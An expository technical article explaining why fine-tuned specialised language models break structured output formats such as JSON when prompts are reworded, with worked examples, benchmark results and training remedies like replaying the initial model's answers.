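# Output-format failures of specialised language models under reworded prompts, and how to measure them

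## What a format failure is and when rewording matters

A language model is a program that continues text, and companies increasingly connect these models directly to other software. For example, a model reads an invoice or a medical record, and a second program extracts values from the reply and stores them. The second program works only if the reply has the structure its code requires. The *output contract* is the full list of checkable requirements on that structure (valid JSON, exact field names, allowed values, length limits). A *format failure* is an output that breaks the contract, whether or not the answer inside it is right. Format failures matter a good deal for *specialised models*, which are language models trained further on data from one field or task, because many of them supply this kind of software.

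In an invented example, a clinic runs a model specialised in diagnosis with the prompt "Read the case below. Return a JSON object with the keys 'answer' and 'explanation'." The model returns `{"answer": "iron-deficiency anaemia", "explanation": "low ferritin, small red cells"}`, and the clinic's program files the value of "answer". A colleague then rewords the prompt to "What is the most likely diagnosis, and why? Reply in JSON, with 'answer' and 'explanation' as the keys." Now the model returns `{"diagnosis": "iron-deficiency anaemia", "reasoning": "low ferritin, small red cells"}`. The diagnosis is still correct, and both prompts ask for the same two keys, but the program finds no "answer" key and files nothing.

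### From prompt to data

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a decoding rule picks one, and the model repeats the process with that token added to the text. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token. *Sampled decoding* picks one at random according to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has concentrated them on the most probable tokens or spread them more evenly.

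The decoding rule affects how a format failure shows up. Suppose that, after the opening brace and quotation mark, the clinic's first prompt gives "answer" a probability of 0.55 and "diagnosis" 0.40, and the second prompt gives 0.45 and 0.50. Greedy decoding would produce the right key every time with the first prompt and the wrong key every time with the second. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would produce the wrong key in 40% of runs with the first prompt and 50% with the second, so one run per prompt would reveal very little. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses greedy decoding so that others can reproduce the results, but many deployed systems use sampling.

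The probabilities come from training, which runs in stages. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order. In *pretraining*, the model learns general knowledge and basic skills by predicting the next token across trillions of tokens of text, in this case mostly from web pages. Next comes supervised fine-tuning on example requests with good replies, often called *instruction tuning*, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards the replies that people prefer. These later stages make a model answer a request in the form the request specifies. A model that has only been pretrained may instead continue by writing more requests.

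*Fine-tuning* is the general word for further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer who wants a specialised model starts from an existing one, the *initial model*, and either continues pretraining on text from the field or fine-tunes on examples of the task. Updating every weight is expensive, so many developers train a *LoRA adapter* (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W frozen and learns two thin matrices B and A whose product corrects it:

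W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

Here r, the rank, is the width of the thin matrices, and α scales the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the original. In *FMBench*, a benchmark of formatting in Markdown, the light notation chat assistants use for headings, lists and tables, Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026) trained adapters of this rank with α at 64. They attached them to only two of the matrices in each attention layer, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. A small adapter can still change how a model formats its output, because it acts on every token the model writes.

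A *chat template* converts a conversation into the single stream of tokens that the model receives, adding special markers to show where each turn begins and ends and whose turn it is. *LFM2.5 VL 3B*, Liquid AI's model card for a small model for images and text, shows a typical template. Markers open and close the system's turn, which holds standing instructions, and then the user's turn. A final marker opens the assistant's turn, which the model then completes. Changing the template alters the model's input even if the request's wording stays the same, so template changes need to be controlled separately from rewording.

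*JSON* is a plain-text notation for data. Braces enclose an object made of keys and values, and square brackets enclose a list. A *parser* is a program that turns this text into data. A strict parser rejects the whole text if it has a missing brace, an introductory sentence, or a *code fence* (the triple backticks that models often put around code). A *schema* specifies the keys, value types and limits required of the parsed data. The clinic's second output passes the parser and fails only against the schema.

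Liquid AI's *IFStruct* (June 2026), a test of structured output alone, shows how many rules a contract can contain. Its checker fails the whole output if it breaks any rule. The checker first examines the overall response for its notation (JSON or the similar YAML), its top-level structure (a bare list or an object under a named key), the number of items, whether a code fence is required or forbidden, and whether comments may surround the data. It then checks every nested object. Required fields must be present, fields outside the schema are not allowed, and a true/false value is not accepted as a number.

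### Right answers in the wrong form, and the reverse

People often speak of a model "getting it wrong" when they mean quite different events. In the clinic's case, with iron-deficiency anaemia as the correct diagnosis, four kinds of bad output are possible:

| Output | Form | Answer | What the clinic's program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis under the key "diagnosis" | wrong | right | finds no "answer" and files nothing |
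| Both keys as requested, with "thalassaemia" under "answer" | right | wrong | files the wrong diagnosis |
| A plain sentence that names thalassaemia | wrong | wrong | stops with a parser error |
| An apology, or JSON that breaks off halfway | usually wrong | absent or incomplete | usually stops with a parser error |

An output that keeps the contract and is also correct is a *joint success*. A wrong answer, in whatever form, is a *content failure*.

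The failure in the first row is the one that makes a specialised model seem to lack knowledge it has. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in Markdown, where models produce broken nested lists, malformed tables and unclosed code fences around content that is largely correct. These errors involve only a few tokens, and a person would hardly notice some of them, but a program may be unable to parse any of the reply.

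The second row is usually worse for the person who relies on the system. *Introducing the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB)*, the company Interfaze's account of its own test, gives the example of an invented invoice total under the right key and with the right type. This is a *silent failure*, because nothing raises an error and later steps use the false number. In Interfaze's results, the leading models score close to the maximum on every structural measure, so their remaining errors are largely silent failures. A test of form alone cannot catch these, and Liquid AI acknowledges that a model can ignore a request for ten lines of poetry and still pass IFStruct if the fields are as specified.

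Refusals and truncated outputs should be counted separately, even though most of them also break the contract. A refusal comes from the model's training about what to decline, while a truncated output comes from a length limit set by the operator. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) evaluated its models with a cap of 2,048 tokens, while some developers allow more than 65,000 so that a model can reason at length before it answers. If the clinic's model hits the cap in the middle of "explanation", the closing brace is missing and the parser rejects the text, even though it already contains the correct diagnosis. Raising the cap fixes this without retraining. A refusal can also meet the format requirements, with "I cannot give medical advice" as the value of "answer", in which case the clinic's program records the refusal as a diagnosis.

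### Where rewording comes from

A *rewording* changes a prompt's wording but keeps the task and every format requirement the same. In an example from Dong and colleagues, one prompt asks for a blog post on sleep "with at least 400 words", and its rewording asks for a blog-style article and adds that "the post should be at least 400 words long". The same checking program, with the same settings, can judge both replies. If the second prompt had asked for around 450 words, the requirement would have changed, and a worse result might mean only that the new requirement is harder.

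The most obvious source of rewording is users who write their own requests. They will describe the same table of invoices in different ways, and many will describe it messily. Liquid AI tried to imitate this in IFStruct by presenting schemas as bullet points, annotated examples, ASCII tables, JSON Schema and other formats, then having a language model rewrite half of the prompts as natural chat. Some of the rewritten prompts read like a user thinking out loud and changing the fields several times before settling on the final ones. They are messier than what a developer would write, and probably closer to what people type into a public chat window.

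Developers are the second source of rewording. They shorten a template to save tokens, add a sentence after a complaint, or translate it for a new market, and they rarely think of these edits as changes to the system. The third source is other models. In multi-agent systems, one model splits up a task and writes the prompts for the others, so the wording can differ on every call without anyone reading it.

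Many specialised models don't receive reworded prompts in daily use. For example, a program that fills one fixed template with each new patient record sends new data in the same words every time. For such a system, a test with thirty rewordings measures a risk that rarely arises, and performance on the template in use matters far more than the average over thirty others. Rewording becomes relevant when someone edits the template, so it is sensible to rerun the format test after each edit, as one would after a change to code.

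Confident claims about how much harm ordinary rewording does are easier to find than measurements. Wang and colleagues write that small variations in phrasing can cause disproportionate formatting errors, but they make this claim in a review of earlier methods, and their own experiments do not compare rewordings of one prompt. IFStruct varies the wording widely but samples the presentation style independently of the schema, so its total score mixes the effects of hard schemas and awkward phrasings.

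Natural rewording also differs from deliberate attack. An attacker searches through thousands of phrasings, including nonsense strings, and needs only one that breaks the system. Ordinary users and developers do not search for failures, so what matters to them is how often a reasonable phrasing fails. A model may rarely fail on reasonable phrasings and still be vulnerable to attack. Attack is a security problem with its own methods and literature.

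### IFEval, the standard test

Most published figures on how well models follow format instructions come from IFEval, which was introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It was built at Google so that neither human graders nor a second model would have to judge the replies. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more instructions that a short program can check, drawn from 25 types. Some types concern keywords, length, language, capital letters or punctuation, for example using a word at least three times, writing 450 to 500 words, or using no commas. Six types fall under what the paper calls detectable format, including a fixed number of bullet points, a choice from listed options, and JSON for the entire output.

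Zhou and colleagues wrote the IFEval prompts by attaching one to three random instructions to a simple task, using a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then checking and editing every prompt by hand. They varied the phrasing because, with one stock phrase per instruction, a model that had only learned to respond to that phrase would look the same as one that could follow the instruction however it was worded. But the varied phrasings belong to different tasks, and each prompt appears in only one wording, so an IFEval score does not measure how a model would respond if the same request were reworded. Dong and colleagues later extended the test to groups of related prompts, under the name IFEval++.

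IFEval yields four scores. The *instruction-level* score counts every instruction separately, and the *prompt-level* score counts a prompt only if the reply satisfies all of its instructions. In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters satisfied 647 of the 834 instructions (77.6%), but only 380 of the 541 prompts (70.2%). A reply meets an output contract only if it meets every requirement, so the prompt-level score is the closer guide to whether a model will meet one.

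Each of these two scores has a strict and a loose version. *Strict* scoring checks the reply as it stands. *Loose* scoring checks eight versions of the reply and accepts it if any one passes. These are the original and the versions made by deleting the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. This is meant to forgive openings like "Sure, here it is:". *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the case that matters most for software, in which valid JSON after a line of preamble passes the loose check but fails the strict one. A parser that expects pure JSON would also reject it. Loose scoring can also accept replies that break the instructions, as Zhou and colleagues concede, because deleting a line can bring an overlong reply under its word limit.

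An IFEval score can mislead by several points if it isn't labelled as prompt-level or instruction-level, and as strict or loose. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, reports all four scores for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ranging from 87.8% (prompt-level, strict) to 93.2% (instruction-level, loose).

In 2023 GPT-4 scored 76.9% on IFEval's strict prompt-level measure, and Google's smaller PaLM 2 S scored 43.1%. Leading models now score above 90%. Dong and colleagues measured 95.9% for GPT-5, and in February 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reported 94.8% for GPT-5.2, 93.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Small models can score this high too. In November 2026 the best score on the tracker LLM Reference's *IFEval* page was 96.8%, and LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, was less than a point behind. Because the test has only 541 prompts,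 a score of 96% has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way from the selection of prompts alone. Developers also use different decoding settings, so the order of the top models is almost meaningless.

Models score lower when the constraints are unfamiliar. IFBench is a later test with constraint types that IFEval lacks. In the same comparison by Qwen, GPT-5.2 scores 75.4% on IFBench and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 58.0%. A model's IFEval score evidently reflects, in part, skill at IFEval's own 25 constraint types.

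The larger limitation is that the test does not check whether the model did the main task. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) point this out about both IFEval and IFBench in *LIFT*, a benchmark that scores content and constraints together. One of the sample prompts in the IFEval paper asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests the name, location and year, and sets a limit of 487 words. The checker counts the words but does not check whether the three requested items are present or whether the name is right. The JSON instruction requires only that the output be JSON and prescribes no keys, so the clinic's second output, which left its program with nothing to file, would satisfy it.

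Scores still differ widely on tests that check keys and types, at least among the small models that developers often specialise. On IFStruct, Liquid AI found that Google's gemma-4-31B scored 95.9%, Qwen3-8B 79.8% and Qwen3.5-4B 36.3%. All three are general models that had not been trained further for a single field.

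## Why specialised models stop following format instructions, and what training prevents it

The low scores on IFStruct come from general models. Further training for one field can lower format scores even more, sometimes by tens of points, while the model's knowledge stays roughly the same. Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the training answers more probable, but it does nothing to preserve abilities that those answers don't use. A typical set of medical or legal question-answer pairs contains no request for JSON, a fixed opening phrase or three bullet points. How well the model keeps those abilities then depends on choices that developers seldom make with format in mind, such as the length of the training answers.

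The studies in this section compare a model before and after further training, and most give each request in only one wording. They can explain why a specialised model follows formats less well, but those that use one wording can't show whether it also becomes more sensitive to wording.

### No instruction tuning after continued pretraining

Continued pretraining on medical articles makes a model better at continuing medical articles. If a developer starts from a model that has only been pretrained and does no further training after this step, the resulting model has had no instruction tuning. Meditron-7B, a medical model whose published results a later section examines, was built this way. Starting from a chat model is safer, but articles contain no requests or replies, so long training on them could still weaken the model's ability to follow instructions.

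Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, measured how much specialisation training affects format. For each of three medical models, they computed the change in weights from specialisation, T = θ_tuned − θ_initial. They then ran each model on ten medical tests, with and without T subtracted. Subtracting all of T restores the initial weights, so the tests compared each model before and after specialisation. The system prompt contained instructions to put reasoning between special markers, give the answer in a set format, and stop after the answer.

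| Medical model | Starting point | Reasoning between markers | Valid answer format | Stops after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Aloe-8B-Alpha | pretraining only | 0.0% → 89.0% | 54.7% → 99.6% | 0.5% → 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | pretraining only | 18.5% → 0.6% | 98.6% → 100% | 15.3% → 97.9% |
| MediPhi | instruction-tuned | 62.0% → 39.5% | 98.5% → 98.3% | 86.1% → 83.2% |

The Llama row shows how a model without an instruction stage can fail to give answers a parser can read. Before fine-tuning, barely half of its answers followed the set format, and it almost never stopped after answering. Its accuracy on CareQA, a medical exam with four options per question, was 9.4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the score mostly reflects unusable output. Accuracy after fine-tuning was 67.8%, and someone who looked only at accuracy would wrongly credit all of the gain to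 medical knowledge.

The other two rows show a more mixed pattern. Qwen's pretrained model already gave valid answers 98.6% of the time, perhaps because its pretraining text contained many questions with answers, and its main fault was continuing to write after the answer. Aloe-Beta learned to stop but almost never used the reasoning markers. MediPhi, which began as an instruction-tuned model, lost 22 points on the markers. The most likely explanation is that each model adopted the conventions of its fine-tuning examples, and kept following a format requirement if those examples also followed it.

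A model's label is weak evidence of whether it will follow format instructions. Zou (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following*, trained LoRA adapters on different kinds of data and tested each on tasks other than its own. In the most striking case, an adapter trained on instruction data raised the share of correct answers on a numeric benchmark from 13% to 63%, while the prompt-level IFEval score fell from 25.0% to 14.3%. These IFEval scores, and the 17.9% scored by an adapter trained on numeric reasoning, are consistent with a subset of 28 prompts, so the number of prompts followed correctly may have fallen only from seven to four.

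Zou also repeated the training with other random seeds and models. The study's summary measure, the numeric gain minus the IFEval gain, stayed clearly positive over five seeds of Qwen3-8B and on two further models, but was slightly negative for Qwen2.5-7B with a lighter adapter. However, a large numeric gain makes this difference positive even if the IFEval score doesn't change. The study is good evidence that an adapter labelled "instruction-tuned" won't necessarily follow format instructions better, and weaker evidence that such training harms format-following.

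### Training answers that are all short or all of one shape

In 2022, researchers at Google and UCLA described a related problem called *format specialization*. They found that a model fine-tuned on a single task overfits to that task's output format at the very beginning of training, and then does worse on tasks that need another format. Their remedy, ProMoT, first freezes the model and trains only a *soft prompt*, a short series of learned vectors that goes before the input and can encode the format. It then trains the model itself with the soft prompt attached. The user removes the soft prompt for other tasks.

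Chat models show much the same problem. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini-instruct) separately on two domains, with 9,600 question-answer pairs per domain. They drew one domain from energy and engineering documents and the other from biomedical articles published after all three models were released. They then compared the six specialised models with the original three on fixed subsets of five general benchmarks.

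The IFEval score fell by 45 points on average, and by at least 33 points in every case. SmolLM3 did worst. After biomedical training, its accuracy on the new questions rose by 21 points, but its IFEval score dropped from 71% to 9%. Scores fell by 36 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, by 31 on a coding test and by 28 on mathematics. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average loss was 0.4 points.

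Shi and colleagues scored MMLU differently from the other tests. They took the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability, so a model could score well even if it no longer wrote usable answers. The contrast with the other tests suggests that fine-tuning damaged the model's ability to write answers far more than its knowledge. But MMLU also covers different material, so scoring the same questions both ways would be more convincing.

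BIG-Bench Hard comes closer to that, because the records separate wrong answers from unreadable ones. A parser given each task's answer type failed to extract an answer from 6% of the initial models' outputs and 45% of the specialised models' outputs. Out of 1,620 outputs, correct answers fell from 1,154 to 571 and unreadable ones rose from 96 to 721. Among the outputs the parser could read, the share of correct answers fell from 76% to 64%. Most of the loss therefore came from format failures, but the readable answers also got worse. The counts don't show how many of the 721 unreadable outputs contained the right answer.

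An obvious explanation is the length of the training answers, which averaged about 30 tokens, against about 340 for the initial models' answers to general instructions. After fine-tuning, the median reply to an IFEval prompt fell from 190 words to 20. For example, one prompt asked for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. SmolLM3 wrote a proper letter before its biomedical training, but afterwards it wrote a single eight-word sentence beginning with a capital P.

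Short replies might fail IFEval simply by missing word counts. Shi and colleagues checked this by type of constraint:

| Constraint | Initial models | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Length (words, sentences, paragraphs) | 59.4% | 48.4% |
| Format (sections, lists, JSON) | 89.8% | 35.2% |
| Required opening or closing phrase | 89.7% | 12.8% |
| Required content (placeholders, postscript) | 100% | 23.6% |
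| Letter case | 84.1% | 63.8% |
| Punctuation | 90.5% | 81.0% |

Length constraints lost only 11 points, while constraints on structure or specific content lost 55 or more. Some of the constraints with the smallest losses, such as a ban on commas, are ones that a terse reply often satisfies by accident. An output contract consists almost entirely of constraints on structure and specific content.

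Reply length predicts the loss of instruction-following well, though it may not cause it. Across 60 models that Shi and colleagues trained by various methods, the rank correlation between a model's relative reply length and its change on IFEval was 0.77. But longer replies also failed more often. On prompts that the initial model had handled correctly, the specialised models failed 20% of the time when their reply was within 25% of the original length, 49% when it was more than 25% longer, and 70% when it was under a quarter of the original length. Distance from the initial model's way of answering seems to matter more than brevity.

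Training a model on a single elaborate format doesn't guarantee that it will follow that format. Sathish (2026), in *Pramana*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 55 logic problems, each solved in the same six phases from classical Indian logic. The model answered all ten new problems correctly but kept to the strict format in four. With ten cases, the true rate of following the format could be between about 12% and 74%. Still, the model clearly learned to reach the right answers more reliably than it learned to follow the format.

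General chat models have habits of this kind too. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) collects instructions that contradict the conventions of ordinary fine-tuning data, such as a request for advice on several points without bullets, lists or paragraph breaks. In English, scores on this category ran from 16% for a small Qwen3 model to 73% for GPT-5, though newer models have since replaced all of those tested. The Qwen3-235B variant that reasons before answering scored 58%, while the one that doesn't scored 22%. The two variants also differ in training, but the gap suggests that models can sometimes override a learned convention.

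### One prompt template in training

Suppose the clinic fine-tunes its model on 10,000 cases, all with the first prompt, and every training answer has the keys "answer" and "explanation". Because the same keys are always right, the model can reach the same training loss whether or not its output depends on the instruction that names them. Fine-tuning therefore does nothing to preserve the link between the wording of a format instruction and the form of the output.

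The model may then produce those two keys in response to anything, in which case it can handle a reworded prompt but not a change in the required output format. Or it may produce them only when the prompt uses the exact wording of the template. Wang and colleagues write, again without testing it themselves, that fine-tuning for a format often overfits to surface regularities such as a fixed order of fields, and that slight changes to the instructions then make results worse.

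The standard advice is to vary the prompt templates in training, but rewording only the questions did not stop IFEval scores from collapsing in *InstructReplay*. Its 9,600 questions per domain covered 3,561 groups of facts, or about 2.7 questions for each. When only the question's wording changes, the answer's form stays constant, so the model gets no practice in adapting it. Useful variation would change the format requirement and its wording, with training answers that change to match.

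### A chat template at use that differs from the one in training

A model learns to reply after the particular markers that a chat template places around each message. If the training script uses one template and the serving software another, the model receives token sequences that were rare or absent in training. It may then revert to behaviour from pretraining, such as continuing the user's text. This mismatch can occur even if nobody edits a prompt, for instance when the serving software applies the template stored with the initial model.

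Shi and colleagues used each model's own template throughout, so they did not measure a mismatch of this kind. One of their side experiments shows how easily a template and a dataset can conflict. With reasoning switched off, SmolLM3's template opens the model's turn with an empty reasoning block. In a public dataset used for comparison, 986 of 1,920 academic answers began with the same empty block, so the training text for those answers contained it twice. After training on this dataset's academic answers, SmolLM3 gave a probability of about 0.3 to starting its turn with another block, compared with 0.00 for the initial model. When they deleted the block from the data and retrained, the probability returned to 0.00.

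This is unusually direct evidence of cause, because a single change made the symptom disappear. The probability was measured on MMLU prompts. If it also held for the clinic's prompts, sampled decoding would put an unexpected block before the opening brace in about three out of ten replies. Greedy decoding would probably hide the fault, at least until a change in wording made the block's first token the most likely start to the reply.

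### Replaying the initial model's own answers

The remedy that gives *InstructReplay* its name adds a second task to fine-tuning. Before training, the initial model answers 9,600 general instructions once, in its own chat template, and the developer saves the answers. The instructions cover following constraints, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation in equal parts. During fine-tuning, every batch contains as many saved answers as domain answers, and training minimises

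L = L_D + λ·L_R

L_D is the ordinary loss on the domain answers. L_R measures how far the model in training has moved from the initial model on the saved answers:

L_R = average over saved pairs (r, z) of (1/|z|) Σ_t KL( p₀(· | r, z_<t) ‖ p_θ(· | r, z_<t) )

Here r is an instruction, z is the saved answer with |z| tokens, and z_<t is the part of it before token t. The initial model's probabilities for the next token are p₀, and those of the model in training are p_θ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the two over the whole vocabulary:

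KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ) = Σ_v p₀(v) · log( p₀(v) / p_θ(v) )

The divergence is zero when the initial and fine-tuned models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities move apart. Suppose a saved answer begins with a brace. For that first token, the initial model gives the brace a probability of 0.9 and the word "The" 0.1, but fine-tuning on short prose has shifted these to 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is 0.9·log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79 with natural logarithms. Its gradient with respect to each token's raw score is the fine-tuned probability minus the initial one, p_θ − p₀, which is −0.6 for the brace and +0.6 for "The". A training step moves against the gradient, so it makes the brace more likely again.

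The constraint acts directly only at the saved positions and affects other contexts through the shared weights, so the choice of what to replay determines which behaviour it protects. Shi and colleagues used this to test their explanation, keeping the weight λ at 0.25 and changing the material the constraint applied to. In the table, reply length is relative to the initial model, and the last column is the rise in correctly answered domain questions, in points.

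| Material replayed | Change on IFEval | Reply length | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | 0.11 | +15.2 |
| The domain answers themselves | −43.3 | 0.19 | +14.0 |
| Free text from the initial model, outside the chat template | −14.2 | 0.62 | +15.6 |
| General instructions with a dataset's answers | −7.4 | 0.74 | +15.7 |
| General instructions with the initial model's answers | −2.6 | 0.85 | +15.5 |

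The results suggest that training on short answers changes how the model behaves in the assistant's turn, and that anchoring the model on its own text works best when that text is placed there. Anchoring on instruction answers left an IFEval loss of about 3 points, while anchoring on exactly as many tokens of free text outside the template left a loss of 14. If the cause were a general drift of the weights, both should have worked about equally well. It is also less likely that learning new facts overwrote the old abilities, because protecting those abilities should then have reduced how many new facts the model learned, and it made almost no difference.

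The improvement from 43 to 14 partly reflects quantity, because the domain answers supplied only about a tenth as many constrained positions as the other material. Practice may also explain some of the recovery, since a fifth of the replayed instructions were about following constraints, which is what IFEval tests. But the dataset's answers came with the same instructions and protected less. When Shi and colleagues used the same simpler loss for both, which uses only the saved tokens, IFEval fell by 4.0 points after training on the initial model's answers and by 7.4 after training on the dataset's. This favours the initial model's own style over practice alone as the explanation, although each test used only 120 IFEval prompts, so one prompt is worth 0.8 points.

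The result is useful to developers whichever explanation is right. On constraints such as sections, lists and JSON, the models trained with replay passed 90.7% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the initial models. Training took at most 2.2 GPU-hours per biomedical model, and both domains used the same saved answers. More than a third of those answers stopped at a cap of 512 tokens, so a system with long outputs would probably need a higher cap. The numbers may not carry over to much larger models or much longer training, since all six runs had 300 steps and used models of similar size.

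Two simpler measures helped less. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning roughly halved the drop in IFEval score, to 24 points, but the model learned only a third as many new facts. When the initial model rewrote the training answers in its own words before fine-tuning, the average drop was 25 points and the model retained most of the new facts. Rewriting brings the answers closer to the model's normal style, but they are still answers to factual questions and give the model no practice at following format instructions.

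### Stating the output format in the training data

A more direct way to prevent this is to put format instructions into the fine-tuning examples. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested this on models that answer questions about images. Developers build these models by attaching an image encoder to a language model and fine-tuning the combination, which often follows instructions less well than the original language model.

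Two training sets used the same 5,000 photographs. In one, each question included an instruction about the output, drawn from 100 instructions in IFEval, and the answer was written to follow it. In the other, the questions had no such instruction and the answers were not written to follow one. Two parallel sets replaced the photographs with captions to test whether images contributed to the effect. The training used two versions of Llama as the language model, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

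In the test, the models sorted short texts into two classes and had to reply with only a prescribed label. Some labels were natural ("positive" for a good film review), some arbitrary ("foo"), and some reversed, so that "negative" was the right reply to a good review. Models trained with format instructions scored higher than those trained without them, for both images and captions. On one favourable review, the models without format training correctly judged the review positive but said so in a sentence, when the prompt allowed only the single word.

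The scoring separates the two kinds of error better than a plain accuracy figure would. *Recall* is the share of the label's words that appear in the reply, *precision* is the share of the reply's words that belong to the label, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If the label is "positive" and the reply is "the movie review is positive", recall is 1. The scorer ignores "the", leaving four words, so precision is 1/4 and F1 is 0.4. Shiono and colleagues then added their 5,000 examples to a standard set of about 150,000, making up about 3% of the mixture. F1 rose for both versions of Llama. Recall barely changed for the newer version (66.9% to 67.4%), so its gain must have come mainly from dropping surplus words. Recall rose by 10 points for the older version, so the content of its answers improved as well.

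Training on a small set of format examples can thus restore much of a model's ability to follow format instructions, with no large loss on the general test of image understanding. This result covers only one simple format, a single label. In a hand check of 100 training examples, 17 answers broke their own format instruction, so cleaner data might work better. Shiono and colleagues did not vary the number of wordings per instruction, so they did not measure whether varied templates add anything beyond having format instructions at all.

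### Consistency losses and format rewards

Developers can train directly for consistency with a *consistency loss*, which penalises a model for responding differently to two wordings of one request. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) applied one to MedGemma-4B, a medical model that reads X-rays. They compared how strongly the model preferred "Yes" over "No" across rewordings of the same question. In one case, it strongly favoured "Yes" when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" but slightly favoured "No" when asked "Is pleural fluid present?".

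For a question with yes/no probabilities p, a rewording with probabilities p′, and the correct answer y, their loss is

L = ½ [ KL(p ‖ p′) + KL(p′ ‖ p) ] + λ · [ −log p(y) − log p′(y) ]

The first bracket is zero whenever the two distributions match, even if the answer is wrong. When trained with this bracket alone, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, which made it almost perfectly consistent but reduced its accuracy to chance. The second bracket prevents this by penalising wrong answers. With both brackets, the share of questions whose answer flipped fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, or from about 23 to 7 of the 158 test questions. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On X-rays from another hospital collection, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8%.

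This made answers more stable, but the score came straight from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so badly formed replies could not affect it. A similar loss for whole JSON outputs would not penalise a model that leaves out the "answer" key under every wording, because its outputs would be perfectly consistent. The loss would need a second term that trains the model on correct outputs in the required format.

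Reinforcement learning can reward the format itself. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several outputs for a prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the outputs that beat the group's average more likely. Wang and colleagues used GRPO with groups of four outputs on their Markdown task, after supervised fine-tuning. The structure score hardly changed, going from 0.9700 to 0.9708 for Qwen3-8B over the whole of training, and from 0.9712 to 0.9710 for another model.

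The reward explains much of this. Another model summarised the output and the reference document, and the reward was based on how similar the summaries were. Two documents can have near-identical summaries even if one contains a broken table. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may miss such errors, and they recommend executable checks, such as testing whether every code fence closes. They credit an earlier method, ReFF, with using rewards based on such checks to greatly improve format compliance without making the content worse. Their own result is evidence about similarity rewards and provides very little evidence about executable checks.

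A pass/fail validator has limits too. If all four outputs in a group pass, or all four fail, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With a pass rate of p, a group has mixed results with probability 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴, which is 88% when p is 0.5 but only 4% when p is 0.99. Learning therefore becomes very slow over the last percent of failures, where a production system needs it. A model trained with only a validator can also learn to produce well-formed nonsense, just as one trained with only the consistency term could learn to answer "Yes". For contracts that a schema can express, constrained decoding (covered in a later section) enforces the form without any training.

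### Adding weight changes together

*Model merging* combines the weights of several models without further training. The simplest method adds the weight change T for each skill to the shared starting model. Tanwar and colleagues used it to merge a mathematics model and a medical model, both built on Qwen2.5. The merged model did far better on medical tests than the mathematics model, and it beat the medical model on three of nine mathematics tests. The two weight changes pointed in almost perpendicular directions, which may be why adding them did not ruin either skill.

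They tested accuracy, and format is the more interesting use. A developer whose medical model lacks instruction tuning could take a general chat model built on the same pretrained model, compute its weight change, and add that:

θ_new = θ_medical + (θ_chat − θ_pretrained)

In theory, this supplies the missing stage with almost no extra work, but the format skills may not survive the addition. Tanwar and colleagues found that the change from general instruction tuning overlapped somewhat with the changes from the other fields, so interference is possible. Testing the merged model's output format before deployment is easier than discovering failures in production.

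### From weaker format-following to sensitivity to wording

The clinic's problem was that the same contract, worded in two ways, gave two results. A model that follows formats less often does not necessarily depend more on how the prompt is worded. The invented numbers below illustrate this. Each cell gives the share of runs with the right keys.

| Model | First wording | Second wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
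| Initial model | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| After training on short prose answers | 30% | 30% | none |
| After training on one template, tied to its wording | 99% | 60% | 39 points |
| After training on one template, same keys for any prompt | 99% | 99% | none |

The model trained on short prose has lost most of its format-following and all of its sensitivity to wording. The model in the last row looks ideal, and its weakness shows only when a key is added to the contract. IFEval losses like those in *InstructReplay* could come from any of the three specialised models, because each IFEval prompt has only one wording.

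Of the studies in this section, only Sadanandan and Behzadan put the same question in several wordings and compared the results before and after training. They scored answers rather than format compliance, and they started from a model that was already specialised. The 14.6% flip rate is for MedGemma, and without the same figure for the general model it was built on, we can't tell whether medical training raised or lowered it. Shi and colleagues tested newly taught facts with reworded questions, and the models answered about 15 points more of them correctly than before training, so the new knowledge carried over at least partly to wordings outside the training set. To learn whether format-following also carries over, a developer has to give the initial and specialised models the same rewordings of the same format instructions and compare how much each model's compliance varies across them.

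## Scoring the format separately from the answer

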